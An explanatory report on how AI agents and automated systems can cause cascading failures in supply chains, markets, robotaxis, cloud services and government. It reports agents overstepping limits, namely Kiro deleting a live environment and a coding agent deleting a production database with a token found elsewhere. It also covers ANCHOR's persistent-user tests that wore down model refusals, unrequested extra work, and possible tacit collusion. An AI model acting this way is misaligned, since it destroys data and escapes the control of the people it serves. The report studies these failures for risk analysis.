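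The early finding that agents run up far higher costs than people clearly no longer holds for newer models, but they can still be unstable. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models in a similar game. In one pair of runs, GPT-6 Luna faced the same customer demand and the same fire at the supplier's plant, yet the variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of customer demand in the first run and 134 times in the second. The test used only three patterns of demand and twelve periods, too few to rank the models, but it shows that one good trial run is weak evidence of reliability.

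Amar also found that another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sometimes used up its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning and never placed an order. The simulation treated this as an order for zero units. In a real chain, the supplier might mistake a missing order for a fall in demand and cut production, so a company would need to specify what happens when its agent doesn't answer.

### What interaction adds

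According to the formula, faster reactions help when they get goods moving sooner, but do harm when they only make each company respond more strongly to the latest demand figure. If agents process orders sooner and cut the lead time from 4 periods to 2, the bound for four companies falls from 20 to about 5. If the lead time stays at 4 but agents react to recent news by averaging only 5 periods of demand, the bound rises to about 227.

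Copies of one model can also respond to the same news in the same way. In Joo and colleagues' experiment, only the importer received goods through the port, but in three of the four chains the retailer and wholesaler also stocked up noticeably, which drew down the importer's stock just before it was needed. Under the simple rule, the warning made almost no difference to average cost when the importer alone added the expected shortage to its target, but raised it by about 10% when all four companies did so. This produces no obvious sign of failure, as a crash in shared software would, because every agent keeps working and each order looks prudent.

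The experiment doesn't prove that using copies caused the problem, since the researchers didn't test chains that mixed several models. Different models might well make the same mistake. Using copies may even help, since the most reliable chain in Long and colleagues' experiments used one jointly trained model at every company. That might be the best way to avoid everyday swings, but it would greatly increase the model's breadth of use, and with it the risk of a common-mode failure.

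Agents that set prices might also collude without anyone telling them to. Suppose two haulage companies each have an agent that sets freight rates every hour. If one cuts its rate, the other matches it within the hour, so the first gains almost no customers and both earn less. The agents could learn to keep rates high without exchanging a message, which economists call tacit collusion. Amar cites Calvano and colleagues (2020), who found that pricing programs that learn by trial and error can learn to collude, and Fish and colleagues (2024), who found the same with language models.

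In Amar's own game, no agent proposed a secret payment or a split of profits. This is weak reassurance, because the rules banned such deals and the agents couldn't transfer money or set prices. They also knew that the organisers recorded violations. Tacit collusion in freight would do real harm by making goods more expensive, but it wouldn't normally stop deliveries.

### The flash crash of May 2010

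The best-documented case of automated systems amplifying one another comes from the stock market. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed, according to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

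The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades within fractions of a second and rarely holds much for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in one period of about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Such trading raises volume without adding buyers who want to keep the contracts. A program that sets its selling pace by volume then sells faster even though real demand hasn't grown.

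Meanwhile, offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 a few minutes later, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by an official who worked on the investigation (Berman, 2010). The index contract lost about 5% in five minutes. The disruption then spread to individual shares. Procter & Gamble fell 36% at its lowest point, and more than 20,000 trades across more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

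At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 most were close to their levels before the fall.

The investigators interviewed the firms that had stopped buying. Many had automatic limits that halted trading in extreme conditions, and some couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but when many stopped at once, sellers had almost nobody to sell to. Agents in logistics could cause a similar problem, because a common safety measure is to have an agent stop and call a person when it is unsure. If every haulage company's agent did so at the same time, the safety measure could delay deliveries.

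Analysts disagree about how much the big sale contributed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days, and that they and similar traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Berman likewise concluded that these traders hadn't directly caused the fall, though they sold as prices dropped. On this account, the combined response of ordinary strategies to an unusually large order could make the fall worse without any program malfunctioning.

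None of this software was a sovereign agent. The selling program traded without approval of each sale, but it followed a fixed rule to complete a single task. An AI agent might have detected the collapsing price and stopped, or it might have joined the firms that were withdrawing. Regulators responded by introducing pauses in the trading of individual shares, so that firms would stop and restart together. At first, a price move of 10% within five minutes triggered a pause.

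A supply chain couldn't copy this remedy directly. Investors can wait five seconds, or even a day, to trade, but pausing all food orders would soon cause the shortages the pause was meant to prevent. But lorries and ships move slowly, so people have days to notice a strange order and cancel it, whereas traders in 2010 had minutes.

### What the simulations leave out

Companies in the beer game have one product and one supplier, and they cannot talk to each other. Real companies usually have several suppliers, and their staff can ask a customer why an order has tripled. These differences probably make the simulations less stable than real supply chains would be.

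Other omissions could make these simulations understate the risk. Each simulated supplier has only one customer, so companies never compete for scarce goods. Real retailers that expect a supplier to ration its stock often order more than they need to try to get a larger share. Joo and colleagues cite a simulation by Cui and colleagues in which language-model agents bought medicines. Early warnings of shortages more than doubled stockpiling, while the total supply barely changed. If the same thing happened in real life, some hospitals would have large stocks while others ran out. People could die even though the country had enough of the drug, which would be a systemic failure but not a catastrophe.

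Logistics companies today give language models much less authority than the experiments do. Long and colleagues report that in most current uses, a single model handles one narrow task, such as forecasting demand or planning when to restock. Apart from trials in which agents run small shops, chains of agents that all order from each other are still mostly found in research. Long and colleagues advise companies to begin with small trials and firm limits on what an agent can do.

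Automatic ordering is older than language models. In the 1990s Chen and colleagues worked with a large American retailer that set its stock targets with a formula much like theirs. A language model can also read things a formula can't use, such as a storm warning or an apologetic email from a supplier. It doesn't need authority over the order to do that, because a company could have the agent estimate the chance that a port will close and leave a tested formula to decide how much to buy. If the agent failed, staff could enter the estimate themselves and ordering would continue.

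## Road transport: driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city. Many stopped in the road to wait for remote staff, who couldn't answer fast enough.

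A Waymo car has much more autonomy than the FAA's routing tool. It drives with nobody at the wheel and contacts a person only in ambiguous situations, which is close to level 3A on EASA's scale. It still isn't a sovereign agent, because passengers choose each destination and the company can recall the fleet.

### The evening of 20 December

Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At around 5 p.m. the cars' requests for help rose far above the usual level and responses slowed. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

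Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) put the number of stalled cars at more than 1,500, apparently by counting each stop as a separate car. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the figures three weeks later.

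The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings were made without one. But a car that stops in a junction can hold up everyone behind it, so a fairly low failure rate was enough to cause serious disruption.

The city's account is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. It counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and considered this an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency. In seven of the incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Three incidents affected the fire department:

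- At about 2:20 p.m. firefighters arriving at the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it to let other crews in.
- Soon after 5:14 p.m. a disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance, which reached its destination 40 minutes late.
- At about 5:40 p.m. a Waymo car blocked a fire crew on the way to a burning building. Another crew was already there, but ten minutes after calling Waymo, a dispatcher was still on hold.

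The first of these happened hours before the surge in requests that Waymo describes. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. The suspension prevented new trips, but cars were still on the streets, and those heading back to the depot probably had to cross more dark junctions.

Waymo's emergency hotline was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile the city's 911 operators were handling about 40% more calls than on an average day.

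Driverless cars caused only part of the trouble. The city says most of the 911 calls were unrelated to them, and it can't fully separate their effects from those of the power cut. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the number of traffic lights that were out, which is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand.

### How the requests piled up

The failure developed in these steps:

1. A Waymo car reached a dark signal. Its software treats such a junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns.
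2. If the car was unsure whether to proceed, it asked a remote worker for confirmation.
3. It waited until someone answered. On a normal day this usually happens quickly.
4. During the power cut, hundreds of cars kept meeting dark signals, so requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.
5. The waiting cars added to the congestion and sometimes blocked other Waymo cars.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment. The requests had worked in smaller power cuts but became dangerous when a much larger fleet made them at the same time.

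A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 20 reviewers, and each request takes a reviewer one minute. The number of new requests is

requests per minute = cars on the move ÷ minutes of driving between requests

The reviewers can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car sends a request once every two hours, the reviewers receive about 8 a minute and are idle more than half the time. If a power cut makes each car send one every five minutes, they receive 200 a minute, and the backlog grows by 180 a minute.

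The queue grows more slowly as it gets longer, because a waiting car sends no new requests. At 20 answers a minute, the reviewers need 50 minutes to answer 1,000 cars. Each car therefore drives for 5 minutes in every 50 and waits for the other 45, so about 900 cars are standing still at any moment.

| Situation | Requests per minute at first | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Wait for an answer |
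|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day, 20 reviewers | 8 | about 8 | 1 minute |
| Power cut, 20 reviewers | 200 | 900 | 45 minutes |
| Power cut, 40 reviewers | 200 | 800 | 20 minutes |
| Power cut, 20 reviewers, half as many requests per mile | 100 | 800 | 40 minutes |

Doubling the staff or halving the requests would still leave 800 cars stopped. To answer every car within a minute, the company would need about 170 reviewers, and few companies would pay for that many when fewer than ten would be busy at a time on a normal day.

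The order in which reviewers answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that a poor system for sorting them could make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would. If one robotaxi is blocking another, answering the blocked one first achieves nothing. Smith also pointed out that remote help would be impossible, however many reviewers were available, if a power cut took down all wireless communications.

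### Human approval in an emergency

A company usually plans its review staff around normal demand. An emergency produces more requests for review and makes many of them harder to judge. Human approval can therefore fail in the conditions the company introduced it to handle. The same could happen at an airport or power company whose agents refer anything unusual to a person.

When a company's reviewers receive more requests from its machines than they can handle, the company has three choices. It can let requests wait, as Waymo did. It can have reviewers rush, but automation bias may then lead them to approve requests without properly checking them. Or it can let the machines act alone, which removes the human check when conditions are least familiar. A law that requires human oversight leaves operators with the same choices unless it also requires enough staff to handle a surge in requests.

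Since the power cut, Waymo has moved towards letting its cars act alone. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. It has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. More independence is reasonable here because the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals. A company whose agent had little experience of emergencies would have much less reason to let it act without a reviewer.

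The city asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43, according to KQED. It said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but wouldn't give numbers. It also wouldn't promise to connect its software to the "avoid the area" alerts the city sends to keep driverless cars away from emergencies. A state law gave companies until July 2026 to set up a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

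Waymo cars have since blocked streets in other unusual conditions. On 4 July 2026 dozens of them got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). A fleet prepared for one kind of emergency can still get stuck in another, though these incidents don't show that the blackout changes failed, since the traffic lights weren't the problem.

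### The crash record

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone, according to Waymo. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. It bases the comparison on human crash rates for the same areas, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive.

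These are the company's own calculations, but independent research supports the main finding. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, studied four cities and found 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people would normally report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the difference was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one in Austin, where the sample was small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than for human drivers overall.

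Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets, so its cars' good record there doesn't show whether they are safe on freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones.

Waymo's comparison also can't measure the harm from a traffic jam, because it counts only crashes in which something hits a Waymo car. A patient who died in a delayed ambulance would not appear in it. Still, several hundred fewer injury crashes far outweigh three documented delays to emergency crews in one day. If San Francisco had banned the cars because of the power cut, it would probably have had more injuries.

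A major earthquake could change that balance. The city notes that one could break gas pipes, start fires and damage evacuation routes. Hundreds of stopped cars might then block rescuers while the network used to help the cars remotely was down. Nobody can estimate that harm from years of ordinary driving, because it would all occur in a single disaster.

### When stopping is safe

For a single car, stopping is often the right response to uncertainty, because a stationary car can't run anyone over and a hasty approval to proceed could send it into crossing traffic. The city's account of the power cut describes delays and blocked roads but no collisions. The IIHS paper *Rise of the machines* found that other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, so the cars' caution doesn't seem to cause many crashes in normal traffic.

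But where a car stops matters a lot. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't has arguably not reached that condition and still depends on a person. Pulling over to the kerb would be better, and Waymo eventually told its fleet to do that. But even this is harder for a thousand cars than for one, because each car needs its own place to park.

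Some services have no equivalent of pulling over. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so if an agent managing air traffic shuts down, someone must keep the aircraft apart until they have all landed. The UK's flight-plan software could shut down safely in 2023 only because controllers could still see the aircraft and talk to the pilots. If the software had also been doing the controllers' work, shutting it down could have led to a collision.

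Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. Suppose an agent that adjusts power stations becomes unsure early in the evening and freezes their output until a person responds. Demand rises as people come home, so the grid's frequency falls. If it falls far enough, generators disconnect automatically to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse and can spread the blackout. A safer design would hand control to a simple automatic rule that balances supply and demand while staff take over. The operator would need to test that rule regularly and keep enough staff to run the grid without the agent.

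## Cloud computing: shared software that stops many services at once

Airports, suppliers and taxi fleets often run on computers that another company owns. In cloud computing, organisations rent processing power, storage and databases over the internet from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google. An unrelated hospital and airline can stop on the same morning because they rent from the same provider or run the same security program. A large Microsoft outage in November 2026 affected police departments, schools and governments, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

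Only the smallest of the three failures described below, a disruption at AWS in December 2025, involved an AI agent. The two large ones, CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 and the AWS outage of October 2025, came from ordinary software that followed fixed rules.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that watches a company's computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the core of Windows, so an error there can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike sends out new detection rules 10 to 12 times a day, one of its executives told the House Homeland Security Committee (2024). On 19 July 2024 a new rule crashed the computers that received it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount:

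1. In February CrowdStrike added a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 pieces of information to check, but Falcon supplied only 20.
2. In the tests and the first few rules of this type, the 21st entry was a wildcard, which matches anything. Falcon therefore never looked for the missing item.
3. The July rule asked for a specific value in the 21st place. An automatic checker approved it, because the checker also assumed that there would be 21 items.
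4. Falcon tried to read the 21st item, went past the end of the list in the computer's memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had released four earlier rules of this type without trouble, and its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists those successes as one reason the company trusted the new rule. This was weak evidence because none of the earlier rules had used the faulty part.

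CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That is an average of more than 100,000 a minute. Less than 1% of all Windows machines were affected, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. A count of installations can therefore understate how widely a product is used.

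Withdrawing the rule didn't repair the computers that had already crashed, so staff had to fix each one by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some factories and ports briefly shut down, according to *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet connections to detect ransomware attacks, so they could see which ones dropped out. They found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patients, including health records, scans and fetal monitoring. Most hospitals' services were back within six hours, but a few took more than two days. Because the researchers measured the disruptions from outside the hospitals, they couldn't tell how well staff coped or whether any patients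 were harmed.

Falcon contains AI models, but the faulty rule was separate from them. When asked in Congress whether AI had decided to release the rule, the CrowdStrike executive said AI had made no decision in the process.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, customers in AWS's Northern Virginia region lost their connection to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services also use. Computers find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two automated processes left DynamoDB's name with no addresses.

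A program called the Planner regularly writes an updated list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, install the lists. AWS runs three so that the work continues if one breaks. That night:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its list was newer than the one in use and started installing it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer lists, and a faster Enactor installed one of them.
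3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's entry and replaced the new list with its old one. It had checked the list's age only at the start.
4. The fast Enactor then ran a routine clean-up of very old lists and deleted the one that was now in use.

This also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could install another list, so engineers had to intervene. Each Enactor had worked as designed. As with the ordering agents in the beer game, testing one copy alone would not have revealed the problem. The spare copies helped cause this error, whereas the backup in UK air traffic control failed because it repeated the main system's error.

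Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted more than 14. AWS also rents out virtual computers, and the system that assigns them to physical servers needs DynamoDB to check in with every server every few minutes. When DynamoDB came back, a huge number of check-ins had lapsed, and the system tried to renew them all. The renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited new requests and restarted machines until the queue cleared.

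New virtual computers then started before their network settings arrived. Automatic health checks treated the missing settings as faults and removed working equipment from service, which reduced capacity for everyone. Engineers stopped this by switching off the automatic removal.

AWS's support site failed differently. AWS had designed it to keep working without the account database if the database stopped responding. But the database returned wrong answers instead, so the site locked out legitimate customers. A backup for an AI agent has the same weakness if it takes over only when the agent stops.

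AWS's account describes no AI. But the Planner and Enactors ran continuously and nobody approved their changes, so in that respect they were closer to a sovereign agent than most AI agents in use today. Unlike a sovereign agent, they had fixed rules and one narrow job. The fixed rules let engineers reconstruct the failure step by step, which would be much harder if each Enactor were a language model.

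### The AWS disruption of December 2025

In mid-December, AWS engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes to a live system, which was then interrupted for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the staff using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

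Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon says the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

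The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which accepts that they were involved, and the newspaper's sources agree with Amazon that the permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could also have deleted the system. But the permissions don't explain why Kiro chose to delete a live system, which most engineers would hesitate to do. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how many changes people and agents each make.

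The dispute continued in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). According to Fortune (2026), internal documents at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the problem. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI and that incident's cause was unrelated to AI.

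### How a shared component changes the odds

Suppose ten hospitals each run their own computer system, and each system fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. The chance that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The average wait for such a day would be about 20 million times the age of the universe.

Now suppose all ten also install the same component. It fails on 0.1% of days, and when it does, all ten systems stop. If s is the chance that the shared component fails and p is the chance that a hospital's own system fails, then

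chance that all ten fail = s + (1 − s) × p¹⁰

The second term is negligible, so the probability is almost exactly s, or one in a thousand. The hospitals would fail together about once every three years on average.

No single hospital would notice much difference, because its failure rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.1% of days. If the component also halved the failures of each hospital's own system, every hospital would be down on about 0.6% of days instead of 1%. Each would then have good reason to buy it, but the chance of all ten failing together would still be one in a thousand. Hospitals that sensibly choose the most reliable product can therefore create a systemic risk unintentionally.

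If five hospitals used one supplier's component and five used another's, and the components failed independently, both components would fail on the same day about once in a million days. But the daily chance of losing at least five hospitals would roughly double, to one in 500. This is a good trade only if the other five hospitals can take the extra patients.

The figure of 10⁻²⁰ is far too low for real hospitals, which share power grids, weather and telephone networks. If an unnoticed common cause stopped all ten hospitals once in a million days, that would be 10¹⁴ times as likely as all ten failing independently. Such causes are easy to miss. The October outage at AWS took OpenAI's ChatGPT offline, according to the Financial Times, and Haranas lists OpenAI among the customers that Microsoft's outage affected. An airport might use a different company's AI model as its backup without realizing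 that both models depend on the same cloud provider.

### How permissions turn a wrong decision into an outage

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. The agent was a tool called Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described what happened:

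1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login details didn't match.
2. It decided to solve this by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token, a kind of password that programs use, and found one in an unrelated file. Staff had created the token to manage web addresses.
4. The token also allowed the agent to delete data. The agent sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and Railway's system carried it out at once.

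The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane helped the firms rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the missing data, according to its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

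When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of why it acted, since a language model composes such explanations afterwards. However, the agent was working under written rules against destructive commands, and they didn't stop it.

Crane complained that Railway didn't let customers limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway hadn't made that option obvious. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but no time to undo one made through its programming interface. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told them that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

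If the agent's token had only allowed it to manage web addresses, the same bad decision would have produced an error message instead of an outage. Kiro's mistake also became an outage because of its permissions. Both agents were helping engineers with particular tasks, so neither was sovereign. Limiting a sovereign agent's permissions would be harder, since nobody can list in advance everything an open-ended mandate will require.

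### The ANCHOR study of misuse

Broad permissions also matter when someone deliberately uses an agent to do harm. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) tested whether agents that can run programs and manage files by typing commands on a command line would help a persistent criminal.

The researchers used language models to search 5,770 opinions from US criminal cases for crimes in which a computer would have helped, and produced 836 tasks from these. They then trained a language model to play a malicious user who makes a plan, checks the agent's work and adapts after a refusal. The agents had email, databases, cloud services and other tools, but another language model simulated the tools' results, so no real system was at risk.

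Song and Qi tested eight models, with 300 tasks for direct requests and 30 for the persistent user.

| Models | Refused a direct request | Refused the persistent user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 0% |
| GLM-4.5, MiMo-v2-Flash, Qwen3-235B | 55–72% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B | 16–39% | 0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted longest, for an average of about 20 turns of conversation, compared with four or five for the open models. With only 30 tasks per model, a measured refusal rate of 0% is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The rate also depends on how persistent the tester is. When Petri, an existing auditing tool, used a less persistent simulated user, Haiku refused 79% of the time.

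The study scores each model as

harm and risk score = (1 − r) × (h + c) ÷ 2

Here r is the share of tasks the model refused. The harm score h, from 0 to 100, is how much the agent's work would help with the crime. The catastrophic risk score c, also from 0 to 100, is how much damage the results could do if someone used them successfully and kept them running. Haiku had r = 0, h = 98.6 and c = 65.7, which gives a score of about 82. The eight models scored between 65.3 and 82.8.

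Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned h and c by reading records of what the agents did. The scores are relative judgements of behaviour that the researchers deliberately provoked. A score of 82 is not an 82% chance of a disaster or an estimate of how often agents cause accidents. The eight models are older or smaller than the best current models, which might resist for longer.

The agents often did more than the user asked. In one case, the simulated user wanted a secure money transfer and the agent built a cryptocurrency payment system. Song and Qi used this case as the midpoint of a 100-point scale for unrequested work. Depending on the model, 9% to 51% of the records scored above 60. The PocketOS agent also went beyond its task, though no malicious user was involved.

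A model's refusals are a poor last line of defence for critical infrastructure. An attacker who controls an agent's instructions can keep trying to get past the refusals, but can't make the agent use a permission it doesn't have.

### Staged rollout, restricted permissions and reversible actions

In a staged rollout, a company sends a change to a few machines, watches what happens and then sends it to more. CrowdStrike sent the faulty rule to all its customers in one session. If it had started with 1% of the affected computers and waited for reports, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It has since adopted staged releases, and customers can choose when to receive new rules. The drawback is that the last computers to receive a rule wait longer for protection against new attacks.

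Releasing software in stages works best for flaws that appear quickly. It would not have caught the flight-plan error in UK air traffic control, which took years to appear. An operator can introduce a new AI model at one airport at a time, but in a snowstorm or cyberattack, every copy may still face the same unfamiliar situation on the same day. Limiting how fast the agents can act can help in those cases. After the October outage, AWS planned to cap how much equipment its health checks could remove at once. A similar cap could stop an agent from cancelling more than a few flights a minute until a person had reviewed the pattern of cancellations.

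Restricted permissions would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and government guidance on agents recommends them. But a system must keep the permissions its job requires. The Enactors' job was to replace DynamoDB's addresses, so they needed permission to do it. For such actions an operator can require a second approval, as Amazon now does for access to live systems. This works if the actions are rare enough for reviewers to examine each one properly. During an emergency, reviewers may face a backlog like the one Waymo's remote staff had.

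Making actions reversible gives people time to correct a mistake that gets past the other safeguards. When a program deletes a volume, the deletion now takes 48 hours to become permanent, according to Railway (2026). The delay protects data only if someone notices the deletion in time and the agent has no permission to shorten the delay. It doesn't keep the service running in the meantime, so a rental firm could still have a morning without bookings.

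An undo command must also reach the machines that need it. CrowdStrike withdrew its rule in just over an hour, but the crashed computers couldn't receive the correction over the internet. If an agent ran equipment in thousands of unstaffed substations or pumping stations, a similar failure could force the operator to send technicians to each site, possibly while the telephones and fuel pumps they relied on were also down.

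## Government administration: the UAE's plan for AI agents

On 23 April 2026, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would move half of its federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. It promised "autonomous execution and decision-making" in the official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. An agent with that authority and an open-ended mandate to run a public service would be a sovereign agent. The agents launched so far mostly assist civil servants.

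### What counts towards the half

The wording of the target has softened since April. The strategy the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" across 50% of operations, services and procedures, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*. If an agent drafts tax assessments and an official decides whether to issue them, the tax office meets the November wording but not the April one.

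Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, thinks the government can reach its 50% target if AI-assisted services count, especially simple ones with many applicants. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, he added that problems of trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

The announcements don't specify whether the government will count procedures or cases, and the two can give very different results. Suppose a ministry has 100 procedures, and one of them, renewing identity cards, accounts for 60% of its cases. An agent that took over that procedure would handle 60% of the ministry's cases but only 1% of its procedures.

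Under the strategy, the government also wants to train 80,000 federal employees, at least halve the time its operations take, and improve the quality and accuracy of its work by 90%. The last target is hard to interpret, because accuracy can't rise by 90% if, for example, 95% of decisions are already correct. It may mean cutting errors by 90%, which in this example would reduce them from 5% of decisions to 0.5%.

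### Who is in charge and how officials are assessed

Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and deputy prime minister, oversees the project. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. In June the government also created a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data under Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, as Ata reported in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*. The authority both promotes AI in government and develops the legislation on it, so the officials who would have to stop a failing agent may be the ones who promoted it.

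During the two-year project, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole departments on how well and how fast they adopt AI. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, as including "quality of implementation" among the measures. But speed is much easier to measure than quality. A director who holds back a faulty agent for six months immediately falls behind on adoption, and the people the delay protected will probably never know about it.

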